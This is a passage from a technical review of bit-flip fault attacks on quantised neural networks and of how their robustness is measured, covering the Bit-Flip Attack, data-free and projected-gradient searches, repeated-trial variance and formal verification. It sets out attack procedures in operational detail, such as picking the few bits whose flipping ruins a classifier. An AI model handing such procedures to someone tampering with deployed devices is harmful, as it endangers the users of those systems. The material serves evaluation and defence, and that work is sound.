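A device reads more than weights and biases when it runs a network. In *One Flip Away from Chaos* (2024), Gongye and Fei flipped each of the roughly 47,000 bits in the complete file for a small digit classifier, one at a time. After each flip, they ran the file on a board with an AMD-Xilinx accelerator, a chip configured to run neural networks. Accuracy didn't change for 63.9% of the flips and fell slightly for 14.9%. Another 4.5% caused a relative accuracy drop of 0.2 or more, 8.7% stopped the program and 8.1% froze the system.

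The weights and biases made up about a tenth of the file and were its safest region. Only 0.33% of their bits, or about 15 bits, did serious harm when flipped, compared with between 22% and 35% of the bits in the three regions of program code. Among the weights and biases, the worst results came from the top two bits of the output layer's biases, where one flip could lower accuracy from 93.1% to 46.3%, still well above chance.

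Some of that harm came from the scales, which this accelerator stores inside its instructions. In Gongye and Fei's example, a scale of 134 becomes 6 when its top bit flips, and most of the layer's outputs then pile up at the two ends of the 8-bit range. They flipped the top bit of one layer's scale at a time in an 8-bit ResNet-18, and for more than half of the layers, ImageNet accuracy fell to the level of random guessing.

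The NNoM library stores a shift count instead of a general scale, but the risk is similar. If one flipped bit changes a count from 7 to 3, every output of the layer is 16 times too large before clipping. *From Arithmetic to Logic* (Bacellar, Chemudupati and colleagues, 2026) notes that a flip in a shared scale alters every weight in the layer, but that random flips rarely land there. A whole-network average therefore hides this severe weakness too.

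### Flips that accumulate in one layer

In SPINE, the Cortex-M3 study described earlier, Guimarães and colleagues let flips build up in one layer at a time and counted how many occurred before any prediction changed. They used a cheap board with no floating-point hardware to run three networks that sort satellite images into six types of land cover. One has 840 weights in two layers, and the other two have 3,744 weights each, in three and four layers. With 8-bit weights, all three are about 99% accurate.

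After each flip, they ran the network on every image, and a single prediction that differed from the fault-free one ended the run. The campaign for a layer continued until it had produced 100 wrong predictions. The result is a survival curve, which plots the share of runs with no changed prediction after k flips. If every flip had the same independent chance q of changing a prediction, the curve would be

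S(k) = (1 − q)^k

If q is 5%, then 60% of runs would survive 10 flips, 36% would survive 20, and the average run would end at the 20th flip. A measured curve that stays flat for longer and then drops more steeply suggests that the flips cause damage in combination.

The first layers were the most fragile in these tests, while some runs with faults in deeper layers survived many flips. Results from other studies are broadly similar. In the network of Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues, weight flips had little effect except in the first layer. Rahaman and colleagues found that a few early or narrow layers were fragile in every network they studied, and that the large late layers were robust.

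There are at least two plausible reasons. An error in the first layer passes through every later layer, and early convolutional layers usually reuse each weight more often because they work on larger grids. Even SPINE's smallest network uses each of its 840 weights an average of 256 times per image, for a total of about 215,000 multiplications.

Comparing layers also requires choosing between a fixed number of faults and a fixed rate. Rahaman and colleagues flip the same share of bits in each layer. At a rate of 0.1%, a first layer with 1,728 weights gets about 14 flips, and a late layer with 2.36 million weights gets nearly 19,000. If the network loses the same accuracy in both cases, the two layers get the same score, even though each flip in the first layer did, on average, more than a thousand times as much damage.

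### Packed and unpacked 4-bit weights

Guimarães and colleagues also tested 4-bit versions of their networks. A Cortex-M3 can't address half a byte, so a programmer can either pack two weights into each byte or give each weight its own byte and leave half of it unused. The packed versions survived fewer flips in every comparison. They explain that flips in the unused bits do no harm.

This advantage may not help in orbit. The unpacked version uses twice as much memory, so under the same radiation it collects twice as many flips. If half of those land in bits that don't matter, the bits that do matter get as many flips as in the packed version. Unpacking would delay the first wrong answer only if it more than doubled the number of flips the network survives. The advantage per flip does hold against an attacker who injects random faults one by one.

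The unused bits are also unlikely to be harmless. A 4-bit weight lies between −8 and 7. If the program reads the whole byte, flipping the bit worth 64 turns a 3 into 67, outside that range. Guimarães and colleagues report that flips in the unused half often crashed the program. They consider this safe because a crash is easy to detect, which makes sense for a satellite that can reload its weights. But an evaluator testing a door lock or a medical alarm would count the crash as a failure.

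### High-order or low-order bits?

SPINE's finding that low-order bits caused most of the silent errors (wrong answers without a crash) conflicts with most other evidence, which points to the high-order bits. Bacellar and colleagues derive the expected squared error for integer weights with random bit flips. When flips are rare, each bit contributes in proportion to the square of its place value. In an 8-bit weight these squares sum to 21,845, of which the sign bit accounts for 16,384 (75%) and the lowest four bits together for 0.4%.

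Experiments also suggest that the most significant bit is the most damaging one to change. In *DeepNcode* (2024), attacks on 8-bit networks selected 158,310 bit flips, of which 80.4% changed the most significant bit, compared with 12.5% expected from random selection. *CRAFT* (2023) covers faults that hold a bit at a fixed value, and found that only faults in the most significant bit of an 8-bit network severely reduced accuracy. The weights in that network were unsigned, so this bit was worth 128 rather than −128.

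The studies disagree less than they appear to, because they count different events. *CRAFT* averages the classification error, and the attacks in *DeepNcode* look for the flips that do the most damage. SPINE counts a run as failed when the prediction for any image changes. A low-order flip can change a prediction if the image lies close to the boundary between two classes, and a large test set will usually contain such an image. In a set of 1,000 images, one changed prediction moves accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points, and could raise it if the original prediction was wrong.

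The way SPINE records errors could also hide the role of the high bits. When a prediction changes, the log includes every flip accumulated so far. Suppose only flips in the top two of the eight bit positions changed a prediction. A run would last four flips on average, three of them in low-order bits. If the results count every flip in the log, low-order bits would make up 75% of the record despite causing no errors.

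In a software-level simulation, a sign-bit flip lowers accuracy. On the Cortex-M3, the same flip tended to crash the run, so it wasn't counted as a silent error. Guimarães and colleagues don't state whether their survival curves count a crashed run as a failure. If crashes aren't counted as failures, the curves overstate the layers' robustness.

Sign-bit crashes may not be a general problem. Gongye and Fei flipped every weight and bias bit on their board, and none of the flips caused a crash or a freeze. Flipping the sign bit of a weight should also be harmless to the program, since it changes 5, for example, to −123, which is still a valid 8-bit weight. An evaluator who sees such crashes can build the wrong value into the program and run it without the debugger. If the program no longer crashes, the test set-up probably caused the crashes.

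None of this explains why the bits worth 32 and 64 caused so few silent errors in SPINE. Until someone repeats the test on other software, it would be unwise to leave the high-order bits unprotected because of this result.

### Curves that count only weight bits

Many accuracy curves include only faults in the weights. For example, all 93.5 million bits in Rakin and colleagues' ResNet-18 experiments are weight bits. Using such a curve to judge a device's robustness means assuming that nothing can corrupt the biases, scales and code. That may be reasonable if the hardware protects them, but otherwise the curve can badly overstate the device's robustness.

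In DS-CNN, a small network, 32-bit tensors hold 9.7% of the parameter bits, the largest share among the six networks that Abumandour and colleagues tested. Random flips across all its parameters reduced its accuracy to chance in 33.4% of runs, and a test that left out the biases would probably have missed most of those failures. The same tensors take up only 4.1% of the model file, which also contains other data.

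It is better to plot a separate curve for each region, state how many bits the region has, and report crashes separately from wrong answers. The evaluator can then weight the regions by size when radiation causes the faults. If an attacker can choose where to inject faults, the lowest curve among the regions they can reach matters most.

Random flips in the high-precision tensors can reduce a network to guessing with fewer faults than a targeted search that leaves those tensors out. Abumandour and colleagues also ran the search of Rakin and colleagues, which uses full knowledge of the weights to pick the most damaging bits, on ResNet8, ResNet18, DenseNet121 and DS-CNN. The search needed between 6 and 19 flips to reduce the networks to guessing, whereas the median successful run with random flips in the high-precision tensors needed 2 to 4.

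## Simulated worst-case search: how few chosen bits are enough

Most work on worst-case curves starts from the Bit-Flip Attack, which Rakin and colleagues introduced in 2019 as the first search for vulnerable bits in a quantised network. Abumandour and colleagues still used it as a baseline in November 2026.

The Bit-Flip Attack chooses one bit at a time. A brute-force search would flip each of ResNet-18's 93.5 million weight bits in turn and measure the damage, which takes 93.5 million evaluations just to choose the first bit. The attack uses gradients to cut this to about one evaluation per layer.

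### What the attacker knows

The attacker knows the network's structure and every weight, so they can compute gradients. They also have a small batch of test images, 128 for CIFAR-10 and 256 for ImageNet, but no training data.

The attacker doesn't need the correct labels, because the search uses the undamaged network's own answers as its targets. The loss then measures how far the damaged network has moved away from those answers. After the search, Rakin and colleagues measured accuracy on the whole test set. They tried batches of 16 to 256 images on ResNet-18 and found that batch size mattered little. The attack was strongest with 128 images and slightly weaker with 16.

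### One step of the search

The gradient of the loss with respect to a weight is the rate at which the loss rises as the weight increases. A weight is the scale times a sum of its bits, each multiplied by its place value, so every bit has a gradient too:

∂L/∂bᵢ = ∂L/∂w × s × vᵢ

Here s is the scale and vᵢ is the place value of bit i, which is −128 for the sign bit. If the gradient is positive, a 1 in that position should give a higher loss than a 0. Flipping the bit therefore helps the attacker only if the bit is 0 and its gradient is positive, or the bit is 1 and its gradient is negative. The search does not flip any other bits.

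Each step goes as follows:

1. Run the batch through the network and compute the gradient of every weight bit.
2. In each layer, pick the bit whose flip should raise the loss most.
3. Flip that bit, run the batch again, record the loss and restore the bit. Do this for one layer after another.
4. Compare the recorded losses, and permanently flip the bit that gave the highest one.
5. Return to step 1 with the damaged network, until it is guessing or the fault budget runs out.

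For example, a layer might have a scale of 0.01 and two stored weights, 5 and −20, with loss gradients of +0.3 and −0.8. In binary, 5 is 00000101 and −20 is 11101100. The table lists the top two bits of each.

| Stored weight | Place value of flipped bit | New integer | Change in real weight | Estimated change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −128 (sign bit) | −123 | −1.28 | −0.384 |
| 5 | 64 (bit 6) | 69 | +0.64 | +0.192 |
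| −20 | −128 (sign bit) | 108 | +1.28 | −1.024 |
| −20 | 64 (bit 6) | −84 | −0.64 | +0.512 |

Both sign-bit flips would lower the loss, so the search discards them. Of the other two, bit 6 of the second weight wins, with an estimated rise of about 0.51. (An attacker limited to bit-sets couldn't use it, because that bit is already 1.)

As printed, the formulas in the 2019 paper rank bits by the absolute size of their gradients and only then check whether flipping them would raise the loss. In this example, they would select the sign bit of −20 and then leave it unflipped. A working search has to discard the flips that lower the loss before ranking the rest.

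The figure of 0.51 is a linear estimate, which assumes that the loss keeps rising at the same rate as the weight changes. However, a gradient gives only the slope at the starting point, and 0.64 is a large change when the largest weight in the layer is 1.27. Step 3 therefore measures the loss again, but for only one candidate per layer, so the search never tests a bit with a low estimate, even if its real effect is large.

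*Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a study of networks that control robots, computes the same estimate for all eight bits of each weight and keeps the best bit per weight. It then selects the highest-ranked weights together instead of recalculating after every flip. Untargeted flips left the robots' actions essentially unchanged, while the chosen ones reduced task success to zero. The number of flips needed for this differed by a factor of around a hundred between architectures.

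### The 2019 results

Rakin and colleagues attacked four ImageNet networks whose weights had been quantised to 8 bits without retraining. They ran five trials per network, each with a different random batch of images, and counted the bit flips needed to bring accuracy below 0.2%.

| Network | Weight bits (millions) | Accuracy at 8 bits | Median flips needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 488.8 | 56.1% | 17 |
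| ResNet-18 | 93.5 | 69.5% | 13 |
| ResNet-34 | 174.4 | 73.1% | 11 |
| ResNet-50 | 204.5 | 75.8% | 11 |

The ResNet-18 row is the fall from 69.8% to 0.1% mentioned earlier, where 69.8% is the accuracy before quantisation. Its 13 flips are about one in seven million of the network's bits. The larger ResNets needed slightly fewer flips than the smallest, so size didn't protect them.

On CIFAR-10, the researchers compared 8-, 6- and 4-bit weights, this time retraining after quantisation. The table gives the median number of bit flips that brought accuracy below 11%, again over five trials.

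| Network | 8-bit weights | 6-bit weights | 4-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 10 | 11 | 7 |
| ResNet-32 | 12 | 12 | 14 |
| ResNet-44 | 11 | 15 | 15 |
| ResNet-56 | 18 | 17 | 21 |

The number of bits per weight had no clear effect. Going from 8 bits to 4 made ResNet-20 slightly easier to ruin and the other three slightly harder, but individual trials ranged from 6 flips to 50, so differences of a few flips mean little. A plausible explanation is that flipping the sign bit moves a weight by about the same share of its range at any width. At 8 bits the flip moves the weight by 128 steps, where the largest weight is 127, and at 4 bits it moves it by 8 steps, where the largest is 7.

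Rakin and colleagues also found that 9 of the 15 flips needed to reduce the accuracy of VGG16, an older image classifier, to 10% were in its first six layers. When they confined the search to the first layer, 20 flips reduced accuracy to 10.06%, compared with 84.61% when they confined it to the last layer. They suggest that an early error grows as it passes through later layers, but add that the flips in ResNets tend to be spread more evenly.

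These numbers are now mainly of historical interest. They come from the first search of this kind, which was run on the weights of a few image classifiers. Later attacks have needed fewer flips, less information or both.

### Attacks that need no test data

The Bit-Flip Attack needs real inputs to compute its gradients, but at least three later methods work without them. A manufacturer therefore cannot rely on keeping its test data secret to make this kind of attack impractical.

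*BDFA* (Ghavami, Sadati and colleagues, 2021) generates artificial images from information stored in the network. Many networks contain batch-normalisation layers, which store the mean and variance that each channel had during training. The method starts with images of random noise and gives each one a random label. It then adjusts the images until their channel statistics match the stored ones and the network assigns them the chosen labels. The ordinary Bit-Flip Attack then runs on these images.

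On an 8-bit ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, four bit flips chosen this way reduced accuracy from 75.96% to 13.94%. After 30 flips, average accuracy was 3.6%, about the same as with real images. The artificial images were less effective against VGG16 on CIFAR-10, where accuracy after 30 flips was still 24.3%, compared with 11.5% using real images.

The method may be harder to use against a microcontroller, because integer-only software often merges the batch-normalisation layers into the weights before deployment. Someone who reads the weights off a device may therefore not find the statistics. *ZeBRA* (2021) also generates its own data.

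*Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* (Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv, 2025) presents DNL, an attack that uses neither data nor search. DNL ranks only the weights in the first ten layers by absolute size and flips the sign bits of the largest. In convolutional networks it flips at most one weight per filter, because two flips in the same filter can partly cancel. A variant adds one forward and one backward pass on a random input to improve the ranking.

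Restricting the attack to early layers can make it much more damaging. In ShuffleNetV2, a network designed for phones, flipping the sign of the largest weight in the whole network lowered accuracy by 0.13% of its original value, while flipping the largest in the first ten layers lowered it by 93.9%. That experiment used 32-bit floating-point weights, but Galil and colleagues also compared the attacks on 8-bit ImageNet models. Each cell gives the number of flips and, in brackets, the relative accuracy drop.

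| Network | Bit-Flip Attack | ZeBRA | DNL | DNL with one pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 17 (99.7%) | 8 (99.8%) | 3 (99.9%) | 2 (99.8%) |
| ResNet-50 | 5 (99.7%) | 5 (99.7%) | 8 (99.7%) | 1 (99.4%) |
| MobileNetV2 | 3 (99.8%) | 2 (99.7%) | 2 (99.8%) | 2 (99.9%) |
| ViT-B/16 | 10 (90.9%) | 10 (45.8%) | 5 (99.3%) | 4 (99.1%) |

With one pass, the simple ranking matched or beat the gradient search on every network. The table also shows that the number of flips needed can vary for the same architecture. The Bit-Flip Attack needed 5 flips on this ResNet-50, but a median of 11 in 2019.

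There is a complication with counting sign flips in 8-bit weights. Galil and colleagues justify their ranking by assuming that a flipped sign bit negates the weight, as it does in floating point. A trained network sits near a minimum of the loss, where the gradient is close to zero and the curvature h decides how fast the loss rises. Changing a weight w to −w moves it by 2w, which raises the loss by about

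½ × (2w)² × h = 2w²h

If the curvature is similar across the layer, the largest weights are then the best targets. But in two's complement, flipping the sign bit always moves a weight by 128 steps, whatever its value, so the formula gives no reason to prefer large weights within a layer. Negating an 8-bit weight can also take several bit flips. For example, turning 5 (00000101) into −5 (11111011) changes seven bits. Before comparing sign-flip counts, an evaluator should check whether the simulation flipped the stored sign bit or negated the weight.

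### Choosing all the flips together

The Bit-Flip Attack is a greedy search that takes the best single flip available at each step and never undoes it. Suppose flipping bit A alone raises the loss by 5, and flipping B or C alone raises it by 4. Flipping A with either of the others raises it by 9, while flipping B and C together raises it by 20. With a budget of two flips, a greedy search takes A first and so raises the loss by only 9.

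Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues (2021), in *Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness*, avoid committing to one flip at a time. Their attack takes the budget S as an input and adjusts all the flips together, using projected gradient ascent:

1. Flip a random selection of up to S bits, with no more than one in any weight.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every weight, on a fixed batch of images.
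3. Move all the weights a little in the direction that raises the loss, ignoring the budget.
4. Round the weights to integers and keep only the S that have moved furthest from their original values. In each of these, keep only the most significant changed bit.
5. Repeat from step 2.

Step 4, the projection, brings the network back within the budget. If a weight has drifted from 5 (00000101 in binary) to 100 (01100100), the bits worth 64, 32 and 1 have changed. The projection keeps only the change to the bit worth 64, so the weight becomes 69. The next round can undo a flip if another weight turns out to matter more.

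Stutz and colleagues compared their attack with the Bit-Flip Attack on a CIFAR-10 classifier with 5.5 million 8-bit weights. They also tested a version trained with weight clipping, a defence that keeps every weight between −0.05 and 0.05. The table shows accuracies converted from their error rates. Each is the lowest found over several restarts with at most 320 bit flips. Both networks had about 95% accuracy before the attacks.

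| Attack | Accuracy without clipping | Accuracy with clipping |
|---|---|---|
| Bit-Flip Attack | 11.0% | 75.0% |
| Projected gradient, any weight, raise the loss | 91.5% | 76.0% |
| Projected gradient, any weight, force one class | 8.8% | 64.8% |
| Projected gradient, last layer only | 8.8% | 64.1% |
| Projected gradient, first convolutional layer only | 10.9% | 39.2% |

The clipped network keeps 75% accuracy after 320 flips chosen by the Bit-Flip Attack, but 39% under the best projected-gradient attack. Running only the Bit-Flip Attack, the older search, would have overestimated the network's worst-case accuracy by 36 percentage points.

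But optimising the flips together can work worse than greedy search. In its basic form, the projected-gradient attack hardly damaged the unclipped network, which the greedy search reduced almost to guessing. Stutz and colleagues say that their attack easily gets stuck if its step size is wrong. It became reliable only when they also ran versions that force every image into one class or that attack a single layer. Forcing every image into one class is an easy way to lower accuracy, and they observed that the Bit-Flip Attack tends to do this anyway. A network that always predicts the same class is right 10% of the time on CIFAR-10, which helps explain why worst-case curves flatten near the random-guess level instead of reaching zero.

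The two attacks also didn't get equal effort. Stutz and colleagues ran the Bit-Flip Attack with 5 restarts and their own attack with 80, using various settings. Each greedy iteration of the Bit-Flip Attack took 1 to 2 seconds and changed five bits, so five runs to 320 flips would take 5 to 11 minutes. Iterations of their own attack took only 0.15 to 0.2 seconds, but 80 runs of 100 iterations would take 20 to 27 minutes. Some of their attack's advantage may come from the extra attempts.

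The limit of one flip per weight also rules out some possible attacks. *DeepNcode* examined the weights that three other attacks had altered in 8-bit networks and found that most had one or two changed bits, while a few had three or four.

A single run of a greedy search gives a point on the accuracy curve for every number of faults, because the search keeps its first ten flips when it goes on to choose twenty. The projected-gradient attack needs a separate run for each number of faults, and its best twenty flips may include none of its best ten.

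*Versatile Weight Attack via Flipping Limited Bits* (Bai, Wu and colleagues, 2022) also uses joint optimisation, but to make a network misclassify one particular image while otherwise behaving normally. It treats each stored bit as a variable that can be 0 or 1 and solves for all of them at once with integer programming. On an 8-bit ResNet-18, the attack succeeded every time, with 7.37 flips on average, and accuracy on other ImageNet pictures fell by only 0.09%. This attack would barely change an accuracy curve, even though it might be what someone trying to fool a face-recognition lock wants.

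### Why the curve is only an upper bound

The true worst case for a budget of S flips is the lowest accuracy that any permitted set of flips can produce:

A*(S) = min A(W′), over all W′ with HD(W, W′) ≤ S

A search returns one W′ whose accuracy is at least A*(S), so the plotted curve is an upper bound on the accuracy the network would keep against the best attack. If a curve stays high, either the network is robust or the search was poor, and you can't tell which from the curve alone.

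The gap was large for the clipped network. Stutz and colleagues reduced its accuracy to 39.2% with 320 flips confined to the first convolutional layer, but only to 64.8% with 320 flips allowed anywhere. Every set of flips in the first layer was also available to the wider search, so a perfect search over all the weights would have reached 39.2% or less.

The Bit-Flip Attack can choose poorly even on its first flip. On the 8-bit ResNet-50 that Galil and colleagues tested, its first flip lowered accuracy by 5.5% of the original value, while one sign flip chosen by their one-pass method lowered it by 99.4%. If that sign flip changed only one stored bit, greedy selection can't explain the difference, because a single flip leaves no combinations to consider. The linear estimate is a more likely cause. A trained network's gradients are close to zero, so they are least informative about large changes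 at the first step.

The number of flips needed also depends on the search's objective. The Bit-Flip Attack raises the loss on a small batch, which doesn't necessarily lower accuracy on the test set, since the loss can keep rising on images that the network already gets wrong. *T-BFA* (2020) changed the objective so that the search pushes images towards a class the attacker has chosen. Stutz and colleagues report that a binarised network, whose weights take only two values, had seemed to need 541 flips to break but needed 35 with the new objective.

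A search can also leave out the most fragile part of the network, as Rakin and colleagues did when they searched the weights but not the biases.

An evaluator can tighten the bound by running several searches and keeping the lowest accuracy found at each budget. The true worst-case accuracy can't rise as the budget grows, because an attacker allowed 20 flips may use only 10. So if a search finds 30% accuracy with 10 flips and 35% with 20, the curve should stay at 30% at 20 flips.

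The results above assume an attacker who can flip any bit. Real attackers may reach far fewer, so *DeepHammer* (2020) searched only the bits that can be flipped in a given memory. In the comparison by Galil and colleagues, 23 flips under this restriction lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by 75.4% of its original value, whereas 5 unrestricted flips lowered it by 99.7%. For MobileNetV2, the restriction made no visible difference, and two flips were enough.

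For very small networks, an evaluator can compute the first points of the true worst-case curve exactly. The 620-parameter network described earlier has 4,960 bits, so testing each one-bit flip takes 4,960 runs of the test set. Testing every pair takes about 12.3 million runs, which might still be feasible for a network this small, and testing every set of three takes about 20 billion.

Formal verification can also cover inputs that aren't in the test set. *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that tries to prove that no allowed fault can change the network's answer anywhere in a small region of inputs. The tool first calculates a range that includes every output the faulty network could produce, but may be wider than necessary. If the answer stays the same across that range, the proof is complete. Otherwise,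 the tool converts the question into an exact optimisation problem and uses a standard solver.

Such proofs give a lower bound on the accuracy curve. If the tool succeeds for 90% of the test images, and the network classifies those images correctly, no fault the proofs cover can reduce accuracy below 90%. Zhang and colleagues obtained proofs for most of the networks they tried, which had between 30 and 5,120 hidden neurons and weights of 4 to 8 bits.

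But by default they allow the attacker to corrupt only one parameter, so a proof does not cover 13 flips spread over 13 weights. Their model of the network also stores each bias with as few bits as a weight. On a microcontroller with 32-bit biases, a network that passes could still fail after a single flip in a bias.

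## Repeated trials: how much the worst-case curve varies

A worst-case search can produce a different curve when the evaluator gives it different images or retrains the network from different random starting weights. Hector, Moëllic and colleagues (2022) measured these differences in *A Closer Look at Evaluating the Bit-Flip Attack Against Deep Neural Networks*. They found that the number of flips needed to reduce a network to guessing, which is the figure most papers report, was the least stable point on the curve.

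### Twenty-five attacks per architecture

The experiments used four 8-bit architectures. ResNet-20 and VGG-11 are convolutional networks that classify the small photographs in CIFAR-10. The other two classify the handwritten digits in MNIST. One is fully connected, meaning each neuron takes input from every neuron in the previous layer, and has layers of 512, 256, 128 and 10 neurons. The second adds a small convolutional layer to the front of this network.

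The researchers trained each architecture five times, changing only the random seed that sets the initial weights. They then ran the Bit-Flip Attack, the greedy gradient search, five times on each trained network, for a total of 25 attacks per architecture. In each run, the search computed its loss on a new attack set of 256 random training images.

### A steep fall, then a long tail

On both convolutional networks, the first few flips caused most of the accuracy loss, and many more were needed to cause the rest. The table gives the mean number of flips for the easiest and hardest to attack of the five trained networks, and the range of standard deviations across attack sets. All the networks started at about 88% accuracy.

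| Accuracy to reach | ResNet-20, mean flips | Standard deviation | VGG-11, mean flips | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1.6 to 3.6 | 0.4 to 0.8 | 3.0 to 4.0 | 0 to 0.5 |
| 50% | 2.4 to 6.6 | 0.5 to 1.7 | 6.6 to 9.0 | 0.8 to 1.4 |
| 25% | 3.6 to 12.4 | 0.5 to 1.8 | 13.2 to 19.6 | 1.5 to 4.2 |
| 11% | 7.0 to 27.4 | 2.1 to 11.2 | 42.6 to 113.2 | 9.0 to 51.9 |

Averaged over five seeds, VGG-11's accuracy fell to 25% after about 15 flips and to 11% after another 58. The last 14 percentage points of the drop therefore took nearly four fifths of the flips.

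### Why the last few points cost so much

Near the random-guess level the curve is almost flat, which makes the crossing point very sensitive to small differences. If two runs differ in accuracy by ΔA, the numbers of flips at which they cross a target differ by roughly

Δk ≈ ΔA / (accuracy lost per flip)

VGG-11 lost about 6 points of accuracy per flip between 75% and 50%, so a one-point difference between runs changes the number of flips needed to reach a given accuracy by about a sixth of a flip. Between 25% and 11%, it lost about 0.24 points per flip, so the same difference changes that number by about four flips.

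The late flips also tend to land in layers where they do little damage. Hector and colleagues broke down the lost accuracy by layer for a set of VGG-11 networks that they had trained for longer. The first convolutional layer received 22% of the flips and accounted for 51% of the lost accuracy, while the layers from the fourth convolution onwards received 48% of the flips and accounted for only 13%.

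The tail doesn't seem to come from using gradients. *On the Effect of Bit-Level Parameter Perturbations in Machine Learning* (2026) describes a brute-force search on an 8-bit hidden Markov model, a statistical model of sequences. The search tries every flip, measures accuracy directly and keeps the one that lowers it most, yet later flips still add little damage.

Hector and colleagues object to using random-guess accuracy as the attacker's target for this reason. A classifier that is right 25% of the time is already useless, so an attacker gains almost nothing from the dozens of extra faults that lower its accuracy to 11%. Each extra fault takes effort on real hardware and may trigger a fault detector. The usual threat model sets no limit on the number of faults, so it treats the attacker as willing and able to continue anyway.

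The random-guess target does allow comparison with older papers, which used it. Targets such as 25% also don't suit every task. A person detector with two equally common classes scores 50% by guessing, so its evaluator would have to choose higher targets.

### Different images and different seeds

With only five attacks on each network, even the means are uncertain. The hardest VGG-11 to attack needed 113.2 flips on average, with a standard deviation of 51.9. For five trials, the 95% margin of error uses a t value of 2.78 instead of 1.96, so it is 2.78 × 51.9 / √5, or about 65 flips either way.

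A security evaluation, though, should report the lowest flip count found across attack sets rather than the mean. An attacker who knows the weights can run the search on their own computer before touching the device, try a hundred attack sets, and inject only the shortest list of flips that works. For the hardest VGG-11, a spread that wide means at least one of the five attacks needed 90 flips or fewer.

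The attacker can't choose the training seed, so an evaluator testing a finished product should attack the weights it ships with, and results for other seeds don't matter much. Judging an architecture or a defence requires training with several seeds, because a single network may be unusual.

One of the five ResNet-20 networks needed the fewest flips at every target. It reached the 11% target after only 7.0 flips, whereas the other four needed between 18.8 and 27.4. Its clean accuracy was no lower than theirs, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the weakness. Using a 25% target instead of 11% reduced the variation only slightly for ResNet-20, where the ratio of the most flips needed by any network to the fewest fell from 3.9 to 3.4. For VGG-11, the ratio fell from 2.7 to 1.5.

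Some later attacks depend much less on the choice of images. The data-free sign-flip attack of Galil and colleagues picks the same weights on every run. The accuracy reduction from its one-pass variant had a standard deviation of only 0.02 over ten random seeds. *SilentStriker* (2025), an attack on language models, was tested with three separate attack sets on an 8-bit model with 8 billion parameters. Two questions were enough to reduce accuracy sharply, and adding more changed the average result very little. So the wide spread between attack sets may be specific to the older search or to the random-guess target. Neither result measures how much a retrained network would differ.

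### One network, two published results

*Defending and Harnessing the Bit-Flip Based Adversarial Weight Attack* (He, Rakin and colleagues, 2020) reports two averages for the number of bit flips needed to reduce the same undefended VGG-11 to the random-guess level. The average was 56.6 flips in one experiment, with a standard deviation of 35.2, and 16.4 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1.14. When Hector and colleagues ran the original code, their average was close to 56.

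He and colleagues had also released a trained VGG-11 that fails after only 10 flips. Hector and colleagues found that almost all of its weights were close to zero, but each layer had one weight with a size of about 3. None of their own five VGG-11 networks had such outliers.

One outlier weakens the whole layer because the largest weight sets the scale. Suppose the largest weight in a layer is 0.3. The scale is then 0.3 / 127, or 0.00236, and a weight of 0.05 is stored as 21. Flipping its sign bit gives −107, which stands for −0.25. Now add a single weight of 3 to the layer. The scale becomes 0.0236, the weight of 0.05 is stored as 2, and flipping its sign bit gives −126, which stands for −2.98, so the same flip moves the weight ten times as far. (If each channel has its own scale, the outlier affects only its own channel.)

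An evaluator can check for outlier weights in seconds by comparing the largest weight in each layer with the typical one. This check is worth doing before any attack, because results from a network with such outliers are weak evidence about other networks of the same architecture.

The choice of baseline also changes how good a defence looks. He et al. reported that VGG-11 withstood 480.1 times as many flips with their defence as without it. If the undefended count was 16.4, the defended network took about 7,900 flips, which is only 139 times an undefended count of 56.6. The same problem affects ResNet-20, for which Abumandour et al. still quote a single pair of means, 28 flips normally and 541 with binarised weights, a factor of 19. Measured against the most fragile ResNet-20 in the table above, the factor would be 77.

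Single runs can mislead in the same way. The instructions for the attack's public code, elliothe's *Bit-Flips Attack and Defense*, include logs of two example runs on ImageNet classifiers. The first flip lowered the accuracy of an 8-bit ResNet-18 from 69.5% to 67.5% and that of an 8-bit MobileNetV2 from 71.1% to 0.2%, although the search on MobileNetV2 used only ten images. Galil and colleagues' run of the same attack on MobileNetV2 took three flips.

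### The effect of the learning rate

The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights. Hector and colleagues trained networks with initial rates of 0.1 and 0.01 and attacked both versions:

- For ResNet-20, the rate made no difference at any target.
- For VGG-11, the lower rate made the network harder to attack, but only for targets below 40% accuracy. At 20%, the difference was almost 20 flips.
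- For the fully connected network, the two versions differed by about 45 flips at the random-guess level.

The VGG-11 comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the rate, because the version with the lower rate trained for 25 epochs (passes through the training data) instead of 40 and was about three percentage points less accurate to begin with. Both versions of the fully connected network trained for 40 epochs.

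In the fully connected network, the learning rate affected which layers contained the bits the search selected. At a rate of 0.01, every flip was in the output layer. At 0.1, 56% of the flips were in the second layer, 20% in the third and 24% in the output layer. Large gradients were likewise spread over several layers at the higher rate, instead of concentrated at the end of the network.

The method of drawing the initial weights mattered less, shifting the count by at most 10 flips in the fully connected network and making no significant difference in the convolutional ones. A paper that credits a defence with 30 extra flips on a fully connected network would still need to rule out the learning rate as the cause.

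### Attacking one layer can work better than attacking all of them

The fourth architecture, the fully connected network with a convolutional layer in front, was a test of the search. Its largest gradients were still in the last layer, so the Bit-Flip Attack made almost all its flips there, and the network looked about as robust as it did without the convolutional layer.

Hector and colleagues then restricted the search to bits in the new first layer, which has 288 weights (32 filters of 3 × 3). This attack lowered accuracy to 20% with over 50 fewer flips than the attack on the whole network.

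The full search could have chosen exactly the same flips, but its first steps led it elsewhere. For a weight that connects neuron i to neuron j in the next layer, the gradient of the loss is

∂L/∂wᵢⱼ = aᵢ × ρⱼ, where ρⱼ = φ′(oⱼ) × Σ wⱼₖ ρₖ

Here aᵢ is the output of neuron i, oⱼ is the weighted sum in neuron j, and φ′ is the slope of the activation function. The error signal ρⱼ comes back from the following layer through the weights wⱼₖ. An early weight's gradient therefore depends on the later weights, and flips in those weights can increase it. After ten flips, all in the last layer, the gradients in the convolutional layer were much larger than at the start. By then the search had made ten flips in the wrong layer, and it never reverses a flip.

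Hector and colleagues attribute the failure to the way errors combine. Several errors in the first layer spread through the network and reinforce each other, but the search compares flips one at a time, so it ranks a single flip in the last layer above a single flip in the first.

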